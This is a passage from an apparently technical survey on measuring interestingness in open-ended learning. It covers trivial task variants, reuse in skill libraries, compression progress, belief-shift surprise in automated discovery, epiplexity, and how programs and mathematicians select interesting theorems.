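Ranks also ignore the size of a difference. If agents B and C are almost equally good, a slightly wider gap in the course may swap their ranks by chance. That swap creates a distance of 0.47, nearly a third of the distance for a complete reversal. If the results on a course depend purely on luck, all 24 possible orders are equally likely, and the typical distance between two such courses is about 1.05. This brings back the noisy TV problem, because such a course would keep looking new. Averaging more attempts wouldn't help, since agents that are equally good on average would still finish in a random order.

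A course isn't necessarily worthwhile just because it produces a real change in the agents' ranking. Forty agents can finish in about $8\times10^{47}$ different orders, so a system could keep finding new orders indefinitely by adding odd obstacles from which the agents learn nothing useful elsewhere.

### Transfer between different kinds of level

A more direct test of a task's worth is whether training on it helps with another task. *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (Dharna, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) studied this in PINSKY, a version of POET for a simple dungeon game in which the player must take a key to a door while monsters give chase. After the runs, the researchers grouped the levels using six measurements, including how many monsters and walls each level had and how far the player had to walk to the key.

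In one run, 66% of transfers were between levels of the same kind. Yet in the runs that kept POET's check on difficulty, 39% to 75% of the solved levels had involved an agent from a different kind of level. Dharna and colleagues conclude that transfers between different kinds of level are rare but crucial. The percentages don't show whether the levels would have remained unsolved without them.

When the researchers removed the difficulty check, the levels became much more alike and the agents solved a smaller share of them. They did only two runs without the check, one with a single door per level and one that allowed several doors.

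A filter based on these results could keep a level only if its agent later proved useful on a different kind of level. Transfer within a kind shouldn't count, because otherwise the filter would keep "collect 7 wood" for helping with "collect 8 wood". But the filter depends on how someone defines the kinds. Two of the dungeon levels had the maximum similarity of 1, although one of the monsters had moved across the map. Dharna and colleagues point out that a monster's position can make a level far harder.

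### Skill libraries with single-use entries

Many language-model agents store what they learn in a library of short programs, written instructions or, in mathematics, lemmas, which are small proved results that help to prove larger ones. *Skill-Pro* (2026) measures the usefulness of such a library by its cross-task reuse rate:

$$\frac{\text{entries reused on a task other than their source}}{\text{all stored entries}}.$$

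A library full of trivial variants can grow quickly and still have a reuse rate close to zero. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) reports similarly little reuse in LEGO-Prover, a system that writes computer-checked proofs. It had learned over 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 were available to the model when it wrote its successful proofs. Only one lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. If lemmas with the same name but altered text also count, six were reused, once each.

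They also reran TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve maths problems. It ended up with 15 functions and reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes, in correct solutions. It did so three times in total across 3,201 questions.

LEGO-Prover and TroVE had both been reported to be more accurate than methods without a library, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested where the improvement came from. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for each problem, so nothing could be shared between problems, and it solved only one fewer of 12 problems. When they stopped TroVE from using its library but still gave it 15 attempts per question, its accuracy in number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. They suspect that the original gains came from correcting mistakes and from choosing the most common of several answers.

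The LEGO-Prover test was small, and its problems may have offered little chance of reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the TroVE questions were too diverse, and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions had in common.

The low numbers could also have left out lemmas that the model adapted instead of copying. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) therefore measured how much of a lemma would have to change for it to appear in a proof. Lemmas shown to the model were more likely than others to resemble part of one proof, but no more likely to resemble parts of two. With GPT-4o-mini, each LEGO-Prover attempt also took about six times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 17.5% of the problems and the simpler method solved 35.9%.

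Newer agents reuse their skills much more. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), a robot learned 27 skills during free play. It later used 14 of them in tests, with at least one skill used in 391 of 400 trials. *SEAR* (2026) reports that robot-control agents using the language model Opus reused 202 skills in 660 imports. But most skills in the SEAR libraries were never used, and the most popular tenth accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses.

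### Being used is not the same as helping

A skill can be used often and still do harm. Feng, Bijoy and colleagues (2026), in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, had agents save either one skill per completed task or one for each subtask. The agents then received the five stored skills whose descriptions best matched their current work. These were the average success rates over 11 models and three benchmarks:

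| One skill saved for each | No library | Skills written as text | Skills written as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Subtask | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

Skills drawn from whole tasks made the agents worse, probably because they included too many details of the original task. A filter that counted how often the agents received a skill would have rewarded some of these skills. Comparing results with and without a skill is a better test, but it requires extra runs for every skill.

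Lack of use is also ambiguous, because an agent may ignore a good skill, which a filter would then wrongly reject. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested whether eight language models could pick out a relevant skill from its name and a short description, follow its instructions and avoid forbidden operations. The best combination of model and software scored 0.613 out of 1.

### Comparing with luck

Researchers in artificial life, who study evolution in simulated worlds, face a similar problem. A gene can spread because it is useful or because its carriers happened to survive. In the 1990s, Mark Bedau and colleagues dealt with this by running a "neutral shadow" alongside the simulation. The shadow has the same sequence of births and deaths but randomly selects which individuals reproduce and die, so no gene has an advantage. If a gene persists far longer in the simulation than genes usually do in the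 shadow, luck is an unlikely explanation.

The same comparison would work for a skill library. A program could replay the run with the same number of uses at the same times but pick the skills at random. If hardly any skill gets more than four uses in the replay, luck probably doesn't explain a skill with 20 uses in the real run. The replay also corrects for age, since older skills have had more chances to be used. This would matter in OMNI-EPIC, where a task may have many descendants only because it entered the archive early.

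The MODES toolbox, a set of measures for open-ended evolution in artificial life, counts an organism only if its line still has living members after a set number of generations. The same filter applied to tasks would remove a silverware arrangement that no later task builds on.

Neither test catches every trivial variant. Comparison with a neutral run rules out luck, but not selection for the wrong thing. If learning progress keeps favouring the task with the next higher count of wood, wood tasks will do far better than chance, and each will have the next one as a descendant. To exclude these variants, the test would have to require descendants that involve something other than more wood, as with transfer.

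### The cost of waiting

Later use becomes known only after the agent has spent its effort, so these tests can clean up an archive but can't prevent the original waste. It is also hard to know how long to wait. Suppose a valuable skill has a 2% chance of being needed in any round. This is how often a filter would throw it away by mistake:

| Rounds without use before deletion | Chance of deleting the skill |
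|---|---|
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 200 | 2% |

Waiting longer before deleting skills saves more of the valuable ones but also keeps the useless ones. In PINSKY, a kind of level could become important again late in a run after long neglect. In *SEAR*, judging the Kimi-k3 model's skill library after the first seven steps of a series of tasks would have led to its deletion, because it lowered success by 26 points over those steps. From step 28 onwards, the library raised success by 24 to 35 points.

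One answer is to delete nothing. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), in which a coding agent rewrites its own program, keeps every version it produces, so a version that looks unpromising can still become the ancestor of a better one. But a large library can make an agent perform worse. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) studied 38 cases in which every skill supplied had helped the model. Enlarging each set of skills to 202 cut the success rate by 21 percentage points. The researchers had picked cases where the skills worked well, so the typical loss may be smaller. A system can store everything and show the agent only a few entries at a time, but it then has to predict which ones will be useful.

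### Estimating transfer in advance

*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* sets out what such a prediction would have to cover. In simplified form, the value of training on task $m$ is

$$w(m)\,\Delta_m+\sum_{m'\neq m}w(m')\,\Delta_{m'}+F(m).$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the expected improvement on the task itself, $\Delta_{m'}$ is the immediate improvement on another task $m'$, and $w$ is how much each task matters. $F(m)$ is the value of later learning that the training makes possible. Learning progress estimates only $\Delta_m$. Most of a stepping stone's value may lie in $F(m)$, which is the hardest part to measure because it depends on what the agent does next.

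Several methods estimate the middle term. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) trains a model on each task separately, records how its accuracy on the other tasks changes, and uses the results to choose the order of training. With five tasks, this takes five training runs, compared with 120 to try every order. The method assumes that one task's effect on another stays the same throughout training, which the paper calls a toy approximation.

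*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) makes its estimates during training. It gives priority to areas where the model sometimes succeeds and where an update also looks likely to help in other areas. The principle is simple. If $g_m$ and $g_k$ are the directions in which the model's parameters should move to improve in areas $m$ and $k$, a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_m$ improves performance in $k$ by about

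$$\eta\,g_m\cdot g_k.$$

A positive value means that the update should help in both areas. This needs no separate training runs, but it says nothing about $F(m)$.

As with *TRACED*, the result depends on which other tasks are included. Suppose a list contains ten trivial variants of a wood task and one pickaxe task. Practising one wood task improves each of the other nine by 0.9 and the pickaxe task by 0.2, while practising the pickaxe task improves each wood task by 0.2. The average benefit to other tasks is then 0.83 for a wood task and 0.2 for the pickaxe task, so a wood task looks about four times as useful. If benefits to tasks in the same family are excluded, both average 0.2.

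For agents that modify themselves, a version can matter more for its descendants than for its own performance. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants. This approximates $F(m)$, but only once there are descendants to test. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) predicts whether a change will improve a coding agent before making it. In a typical run, the new agents solved an average of 29.5% of ten preliminary tasks, up from 17% without the predictions. Predicting saves effort on bad changes, but this result doesn't show that the method can recognise a weak agent that would have strong descendants.

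Feng and colleagues estimate a skill's usefulness from text alone. They compare the embedding of its description with the embeddings of all $N$ tasks in a benchmark, then multiply two scores, specificity and abstractness. Specificity is the chance that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's relevance is spread across the tasks, and ranges from close to $1/N$ if the skill is relevant to only one task to 1 if it is equally relevant to all of them. Vague advice should score low on specificity, and a record of one particular job should score low on abstractness.

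When Feng and colleagues grouped tasks by the average score of the skills retrieved for them, success rose from 22.8% in the lowest group to 31.0% in the highest for agents that worked by subtask. Higher-scoring skills might have been retrieved for easier tasks, so the researchers also split a library in half by score and ran the same tasks with each half. The higher-scoring half gave better results. This is good evidence that an estimate that takes little compute can predict later use, at least when the tasks are known. Computing the score requires task descriptions, and an agent that invents its own tasks doesn't have descriptions of its future tasks.

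## Predicting from compression whether there is more to learn

An agent can't consult its future tasks, but it has a record of what it has observed. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposes that an experience is interesting to the extent that it lets the agent describe that whole record in fewer bits. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write down and shortens the description of every recorded falling apple.

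### Description length and compression progress

A compressed description has two parts, a model $M$ and whatever the agent still has to store to recover the data $D$ from the model. The description length is the total,

$$L(M)+L(D\mid M),$$

in bits. If the model gives each observation a probability $p$, storing that observation takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so good predictions make the second part short. The model's own size has to count as well. Otherwise an agent could copy a page of random digits into its model, "predict" them perfectly and seem to have learned something.

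Compression progress is the number of bits saved when the agent improves its model. If $C(M,h)$ is the description length of the history $h$ with model $M$, the reward is

$$r=C(M_{\text{old}},h)-C(M_{\text{new}},h).$$

Schmidhuber stresses that both models must describe the same history, including the new experience. An agent therefore can't earn a reward just by moving from a hard subject to an easy one. It also earns nothing in a dark room, where there is nothing left to compress, or in front of a noisy TV, where compression is impossible.

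### Three additions to a small data set

Suppose an agent has stored 13 sequences of 12 digits. Three of them follow a pattern it has learned, in which a digit alternates with zero (1 0 1 0…, 2 0 2 0… and 3 0 3 0…). In the other ten, each digit after the first two is the last digit of the sum of the two before it, but the agent hasn't found this rule, so they look random to it.

A random digit takes $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, and each sequence also has a 2-bit label that shows how the agent has encoded it. A sequence stored digit by digit therefore takes 41.9 bits, and one that follows the alternating pattern takes 5.3. Now add one of these three sequences:

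| New sequence | Cost with the old model | Bits saved by improving the model |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve random digits | 41.9 | 0 |
| 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 0 4 0 | 5.3 | 2 |
| 1 1 2 3 5 8 3 1 4 5 9 4 | 41.9 | 325 |

The random digits cost the same before and after, so they earn nothing.

The second sequence is a trivial variant, and the agent earns a few bits from it by noticing that the first digit goes up by one each time. Suppose this rule adds 8 bits to the model. With three copies of the pattern, it would have saved only two digits, or 6.6 bits, so it wasn't worth adding. With four copies, it saves three digits, or 10 bits, for a net gain of 2 bits. When 5 0 5 0… arrives, the model already predicts it, so the agent earns nothing.

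The third sequence starts with the Fibonacci numbers, which makes the hidden rule easy to spot. Once the agent knows the rule, it needs only the first two digits of each of the eleven sequences that follow it, saving 33.2 bits per sequence. If the rule takes up 40 bits, the net saving is 325 bits, most of it on old data. The new sequence is interesting because the agent's computing power is limited; a computer that tried every short program would have found the rule without the hint.

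Unlike learning progress on separate tasks, this reward doesn't start afresh with each variant. If an item doesn't help to shorten the description of older data, its reward can't exceed the number of bits it took to encode with the old model, and a variant of a known pattern takes very few.

But saved bits measure how much data a discovery explains, not how important it is. Suppose the agent has recorded the resting positions of 100,000 forks, each as a single number. Halving the typical prediction error saves about one bit per fork, or 100,000 bits, far more than the hidden rule saved. So an agent that records enough forks makes them worth studying by this measure. Random variation in where the forks land eventually ends these gains, but the agent may have wasted a lot of time by then.

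A skill can also be valuable without helping to compress anything. Schmidhuber assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with later tasks, and he sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. The reward is also slow to compute, because it requires testing two models on everything the agent has observed. The agent may do many other things before the reward arrives, which makes it hard to learn which action earned it.

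### Why a selection rule has to look ahead

An agent finds out how many bits an experience saves only after training on it. In May 2026, Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore argued that interestingness should mean expected future compression progress. An agent could try to learn to predict this progress, but they point out three difficulties. The correct prediction changes as the agent learns, each example used to train the predictor may itself require a full round of training, and it is hard to tell which item in a large batch caused an improvement.

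They ask instead whether an agent's past progress on an object helps predict how much progress is left. They attach the new object to the agent's compressed history and treat the result as one string of bits, $x$. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $r$ steps of computation. As $r$ increases, $K^r(x)$ can stay level or fall. At first the shortest program may be little more than a copy of the string. A fall means that the extra computing time has allowed a shorter program, as when someone finally spots a pattern. Can the agent predict from the values of $K^r(x)$ up to some $r$ whether it will fall again?

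Their main result measures the time since the last drop in an unusual unit. Picture the two-part description again, and let the model grow one bit at a time. If the agent is only memorising, each extra bit in the model saves one bit elsewhere and the total stays the same. A drop occurs when the model captures some structure and the total falls. Let $\hat m$ be the size of the model at the last drop and $t$ the size examined so far. The chance of another drop is then

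$$2^{-(t-\hat m)+O(\log n)},$$

where $n$ is the length of the string and $O(\log n)$ stands for an error term that grows no faster than a multiple of $\log n$. Apart from that term, each additional bit without a drop halves the chance of another.

Counting the possible strings shows why another drop is unlikely. If the shortest description of a string has $k$ bits and the last drop in description length comes at a model size of $m$ bits, then $m$ of the bits describe structure and the other $k-m$ can be anything. There are about $2^{k-m}$ such strings. Suppose the best description so far has 100 bits, the last drop came at a model size of 20 bits, and the search has covered models of up to 30 bits. About $2^{80}$ strings fit the curve so far and have no further drop, while only about $2^{71}$ fit it and have another drop later. If all of these strings are equally likely, the chance of another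 drop is about 1 in 500.

### How the prior changes the forecast

Whether the strings are equally likely depends on the prior, an assumption about which strings the world tends to produce. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three. The length prior gives all strings of the same length the same probability, as if a monkey had typed them. With the algorithmic prior, the monkey types programs, so strings that a short program can produce are more likely. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run. In the example, leaving out the logarithmic terms, their formulas give:

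| Prior | Chance of another drop | Saving if there is one | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2% | 2 bits | 0.004 bits |
| Algorithmic | 12% | 35 bits | 4 bits |
| Speed | about 0 | about 35 bits | about 0 |

So the same curve can justify giving up or carrying on, depending on what the agent assumes about the world. The figures illustrate the trend but aren't usable as probabilities, because even for a string of 1,000 bits, the omitted terms could change the chance by a factor of a thousand or more.

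Under the first two priors, the recency of the last drop matters far more than the size or number of earlier drops. Methods based on learning progress usually give most weight to the size of the latest improvement. But Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that recency is all that matters in the real world. Subjects such as biology and the weather keep yielding new regularities at every scale. A long record of discoveries there should therefore itself suggest that there is more to learn, but none of the three priors captures this.

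### Tests on three simple computers

The theory converts model sizes into running times with the busy beaver function, the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before it stops. This function grows faster than any that a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theorems are physically impossible. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore looked for the same pattern in three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation:

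| System | How it works | Programs tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2-Tag | Repeatedly removes two symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a row of 512 cells, each according to its own state and its neighbours' | About 34 million |
| BF | A programming language; the tests used seven of its instructions | About 2.3 billion |

They ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps and grouped the programs by output. For each output, they could then see the length of the shortest program for any given running time and how much further that length would shrink after a pause.

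In all three systems, the longer the pause since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. The algorithmic prior again predicted more remaining improvement than the length prior. The speed prior predicted more than it did in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where no program finishes very quickly.

No agent used the rule to choose tasks in these tests, and a working agent would face a harder problem. The longest BF programs had 11 instructions, and the researchers could try every one. An agent has to search for better descriptions and will miss many of them, so a pause in its progress may only mean that its training method is stuck. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-calibrated system stays close to the best possible curve, but they don't test this on a neural network.

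The results also don't show how the rule would handle trivial variants. The proofs cover only drops larger than a logarithmic term, and a gain of 2 bits is too small. An agent that applied the rule to a separate success rate for each task could do badly, because "collect 7 wood" would always have the most recent improvement. The rule needs a measure of progress that covers everything the agent knows.

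### Following shifts in a model's beliefs

A simpler relative of compression progress is information gain, the amount by which evidence changes an agent's beliefs. If $P(\theta)$ describes the agent's beliefs about something unknown, $\theta$, before the evidence and $P(\theta\mid e)$ describes them afterwards, the gain is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta\mid e)\,\|\,P(\theta)\big)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid e)\log_2\frac{P(\theta\mid e)}{P(\theta)}.$$

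An agent that is 90% sure of a claim gains 0.15 bits of information from a proof that it is true and 3.3 bits from a proof that it is false. Schmidhuber and colleagues used this information gain as a reward in 1995, and Itti and Baldi later named it Bayesian surprise. The measure usually leaves out the size of the model.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, use it to look for scientific findings in existing data sets without a research question from a person. The system, also called AutoDiscovery, repeats these steps:

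1. A language model proposes a hypothesis and an experiment, having read the results of earlier experiments on the same branch of a search tree.
2. The system asks a language model several times whether the hypothesis is true. The share of "true" answers gives its prior belief.
3. Language-model agents write and run code to test the hypothesis.
4. The system shows the model the results and asks again. The finding counts as surprising only if the average belief moves from one side of 50% to the other.
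5. The search favours branches that have produced many surprises, but it also tries branches it has explored less.

On 21 data sets, with 500 experiments on each, this search produced 5% to 29% more surprising findings than other search methods using the same reward. The comparison supports the search method but not the reward, because the score is the language model's own surprise.

A study with people is better evidence for the reward. Annotators with advanced degrees in science or engineering judged 1,620 hypotheses from searches with four different rewards:

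| What the search rewarded | Share that surprised people | People's rating for interest |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Model says the finding is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| Model says the finding is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Model says the finding is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 |

Measuring whether the model's belief changed worked much better than asking it whether a finding was surprising. People's interest ratings hardly varied, though, so the study doesn't show that the surprising findings were more worthwhile.

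### Surprised by the same thing twice

AutoDiscovery also produced trivial variants, because it measures the model's prior belief for each new hypothesis without telling the model what it has already found. Suppose it finds that fish in one region are smaller in warm lakes, contrary to the model's prior belief. The hypothesis that they are smaller in lakes above 20 degrees can then count as surprising too.

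In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave experts hypotheses that had surprised a language model, each with the five most similar earlier findings. The experts judged that these findings already largely implied 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

The researchers then gave the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior belief. In runs of 200 experiments, the average number of surprises fell by about 37%, from 85.1 to 53.3. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but the earlier findings sometimes misled the model, which produced new surprises equal to 16% of the original number.

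Using this corrected surprise as the reward didn't help. The search went through different hypotheses but ended up with almost the same number of corrected surprises. A likely reason is that the reward only affects which branch the search extends, while the system still picks the next hypothesis on that branch at random from a ready-made set. Agarwal and colleagues therefore changed how it picks:

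- It skips a hypothesis if earlier findings move the model's belief in it by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- It prefers hypotheses whose embeddings are far from those of similar earlier ones.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search instead of at the end.

Over 500 experiments, the three changes together produced about 31% more corrected surprises than the original search. Compared with an original search that also removed duplicates as it went, the advantage was 13%. Removing duplicates, an ordinary filter, made the biggest difference of the three.

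The same language model and the same kind of retrieved findings determine both which hypotheses the system skips and which surprises count, so the score is not independent of the method. The experts didn't judge the results of the new search. If earlier findings have misled the model, the system also skips the experiment that would correct it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting given stronger or conflicting evidence.

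### Learnable structure for a limited learner

AutoDiscovery scores one hypothesis at a time. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure how much a learner with limited computing power can extract from a whole data set $X$. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, they take the one that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

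which is the two-part description length with a limit on computation. The length of the best program, $|P|$, is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that the learner can absorb. The other term is the part that still looks random to it.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and track how the prediction error falls. The area between the error curve and its final level gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. This area is small for random data, because the error stays flat, and for simple data, because the error drops quickly. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

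They tested this on three equally short rules for updating a row of cells. Rule 15 produces repetitive patterns that a network learns almost at once, and rule 30 produces patterns that it can't learn to predict. Only rule 54, which mixes order and unpredictability, has high epiplexity. The result depends on the learner's computing power. In a related experiment, a network with enough computation suddenly did better by working through the steps one at a time, probably because it had found the simple rule itself, and the measured epiplexity fell sharply.

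The order of the data also affects epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves first or the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and it gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned from this harder order did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and much better at judging which side was ahead.

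Of the kinds of data they compared, text had the most learnable structure, followed by chess games and then small images, in which more than 99% of the information was random detail. They also looked at an existing method that chooses training text by how fast the error on it is falling, much as other systems choose tasks by learning progress. It selected text with higher epiplexity than ordinary sampling did, and language models trained on that text performed better on other tasks.

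A million tasks of the form "collect $n$ wood" should have low epiplexity, because a short program can describe them all. Epiplexity could therefore be used to detect when a large set of generated tasks contains little variety. But it is measured for whole data sets, not single tasks, and normally for a learner that starts from scratch. Finzi and colleagues define a version that accounts for existing knowledge, but leave its use for choosing additional data to later work. They also emphasise that epiplexity measures the amount of structure, not its relevance. An invented game with hundreds of arbitrary but consistent rules could have high epiplexity without teaching an agent anything useful.

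### Does what interests people also teach machines?

OMNI and its successors avoid these calculations by asking a language model what is interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that such a model has learned what people would want to learn next, which may not be what teaches a machine most, because people and machines start with different knowledge and learn in different ways. A language model also has no special insight into what it could itself learn to compress. And if an agent explores areas that people never have, human writing may not help the model tell a promising direction from an unpromising one.

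They accept that the method has worked in practice, and that people and machines may eventually agree on what is interesting. The synonym experiment in Crafter supports their objection, because a task that would be pointless for an English speaker taught the agent something.

The best reply is that the language model's task is much easier than predicting what will teach the agent most. OMNI leaves that prediction largely to learning progress and uses the language model only to spot repetition, which looks much the same to most learners, human or not. Correcting the prompt helped even with the synonyms.

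Machines also seem to learn quite well from what people choose to write down. Finzi and colleagues measured the most learnable structure in text, and they note that training on text has helped models with tasks as different as controlling robots and proving theorems. In self-play between language models, the judge and the learner may even start as copies of the same model, so they differ even less.

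This reply is convincing for variants of familiar activities, but not for areas where people have written little. In those areas, a system could check the judge by having the agent practise a random sample of the tasks the judge rejected. If this improved the agent's predictions or its performance elsewhere more than practice on accepted tasks did, the judge would be rejecting the wrong tasks. OMNI's weight of 0.001 would probably give the rejected tasks too little practice for this comparison, so the system would have to set aside a fixed share of training for them.

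## Testing measures of interest against what mathematicians select

Another way to test a measure of interest is to compare it with choices people have already made. Mathematics suits this well because a program can produce true but pointless theorems without end, such as 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and 3 + 1 = 4, and because mathematicians leave records of the results they value. They name theorems, put them on lists and announce them in the introductions of papers. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used such records to test both simple formulas and language-model judges. Earlier programs that invented mathematics mostly relied on their designers' ideas of what is interesting.

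### Early rules for discarding dull results

In *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh compare five such programs. The oldest, AM, dates from the 1970s. Douglas Lenat gave it 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 rules of thumb for building and rating new ones. Under one rule, a concept is dull if several attempts to find examples of it turn up few. AM rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

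The rule about examples removes concepts that almost nothing satisfies, but it lets through trivial variants such as "numbers greater than 7" and "numbers greater than 8", which both have plenty of examples. AM's user could also steer it by naming a concept to show interest in it. AM then explored around that concept, because 33 of its 43 heuristics for rating concepts worked by passing on interest from elsewhere. Since a run could invent only about 170 concepts, some of AM's good choices of concept were due to the user.

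In *A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts*, Lenat says AM eventually failed because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up, so a second program, EURISKO, tried to discover heuristics as well as concepts. AM had made new concepts by altering short programs in the language LISP, which is so close to mathematics that a small change often gave a meaningful concept. The same kind of change to a heuristic almost always gave a useless one, or worse. Small changes to heuristics usually made sense only after Lenat designed a new language that splits each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts. As in novelty search, whether the variants were worth having depended largely on how the program described things.

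HR, a program by Colton and colleagues, can use logic to detect one kind of triviality. Before accepting a conjecture of the form "if P and R, then Q", it tries to prove "if P, then Q" and "if R, then Q". If it can prove either, it keeps that stronger statement and drops the original. For example, it replaces "a number that is divisible by 4 and greater than 7 is even" with "a number that is divisible by 4 is even". The same proof eliminates the endless variants that replace 7 with 8, 9, 10 and so on.

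Another program, Graffiti, proposes inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It rejects statements like "this quantity is at most itself plus one". It also rejects a new upper bound on a quantity unless the bound is tighter than every earlier bound on that quantity for at least one graph in its database.

An agent in Crafter can't use logical implication to identify trivial variations, because being able to collect seven pieces of wood doesn't logically imply being able to collect eight. Even in mathematics, implication is only a partial guide, because every theorem follows from the axioms. A program still has to decide how easy a deduction must be before the result counts as trivial.

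### Conjectures that are barely provable

A newer approach replaces such rules with a measure of difficulty. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, built Minimo, an agent that starts with only the axioms of a subject and sets itself theorems to prove. A single language model, which starts out random, both writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. Each round has four steps:

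1. The model writes 200 conjectures. A separate program restricts its choice of words so that every conjecture is well formed.
2. The agent searches for a proof of each one, up to a fixed limit.
3. It measures the difficulty of each proof by how improbable the model found its steps. The hardest 10% of the proved statements count as hard, the easiest half as trivial and the rest as easy.
4. The model trains on the proofs and on the labelled statements, so that it can write more hard ones in the next round.

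Minimo also learns from the other statements that failed searches usually prove along the way. It skips those it has already seen, because it would otherwise train repeatedly on facts like 0 = 0.

Over five rounds, the agents became better at proving theorems that people had chosen and that were not used in training: 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a game that teaches formal proof. So practice on Minimo's own conjectures transferred to other problems, although the test was small.

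The conjectures themselves were less impressive. In group theory, $e$ stands for the identity, the element that leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Early conjectures included $e=e$. By the last round, the one with the longest proof was

$$\text{if } e=(g^{-1})^2,\text{ then } e^2=e\big(e\big(e\,(g^{-1})^2\big)\big).$$

The proof takes nine steps, but both sides equal $e$ because multiplying by $e$ changes nothing. Adding another $e$ on the right would give another theorem, probably a little harder and no more interesting, which is the same kind of trivial variation as collecting one more piece of wood.

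Poesia and colleagues trace the problem to Minimo's fixed library. The agent can't add definitions or reuse a theorem it has proved, so it mostly makes conjectures harder by making them longer. A growing library would give it other ways to reach difficult results, but a score based on difficulty would still reward padding whenever it made a proof harder to find.

### Searching for a measure with a textbook as the guide

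Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, searched for a measure of interest. Their system, FERMAT, builds a theory from a few starting concepts. It has nine ways to make a definition from earlier ones, such as fixing one input, and four ways to make a conjecture, which an automatic prover then tries to settle. A short Python program scores how interesting each item is, and the scores guide what FERMAT does next.

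A language model writes and rewrites these scoring programs. The better ones survive to become models for the next versions. A program earns one point each time it leads FERMAT to an item on a list of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number-theory textbook. These are the average numbers of items found in a 60-second run that started from basic arithmetic:

| How FERMAT scored interest | Textbook items found |
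|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.4 |
| Novelty, adapted from HR | 5.1 |
| Comprehensibility (few construction steps) | 8.6 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one go, average of 64 | 6.5 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one go, best of 64 | 9.5 |
| Evolved programs | 22.4 |
| Evolved programs with a library of reusable parts | 24.0 |

Novelty was hardly better than chance, which fits the earlier evidence that searching for novelty alone mostly turns up superficial differences. Evolution more than doubled the best result from the other methods. The library of reusable parts made little difference here, and evolution without it did slightly better from the two other starting points.

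The reward in this experiment relied on people's judgment. The final test used the same list as the search, so the programs were tested on what they had evolved to find. The results show that a program can learn to steer towards a known set of ideas, but not that it could identify a good idea missing from the textbook.

The reward also had no penalty for trivial statements, so producing them only used up time. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that even their best measures rated some dull items too highly. One was equality, which is important early on but later led to too many redundant or vacuous statements.

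### Three records of what people single out

Gangloff learned from a much larger record. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written for Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. The study covers its 237,115 hand-written theorems and uses three labels:

| Label | A theorem has it if |
|---|---|
| Marked | The documentation of its file lists it among the main results |
| Listed | One of four lists links to it, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate curriculum |
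| Named | Its description calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" |

The three sets of labels overlap very little, so a pattern that appears in all three doesn't just come from the same famous theorems recurring in each. None of the labels measures value directly. Gangloff points out that mathematicians may cite a result more because its author is well known, name the first version instead of a cleaner later one, or teach a theorem because it is easy to prove in class. They can also overlook a good result in a paper that few people read.

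Somebody thought each unlabelled theorem worth writing, checking and adding to the library, so these theorems aren't typical of what a program might generate. Most of the comparisons are therefore between a prominent theorem and a useful minor one, and none includes a trivial statement like 7 + 1 = 8.

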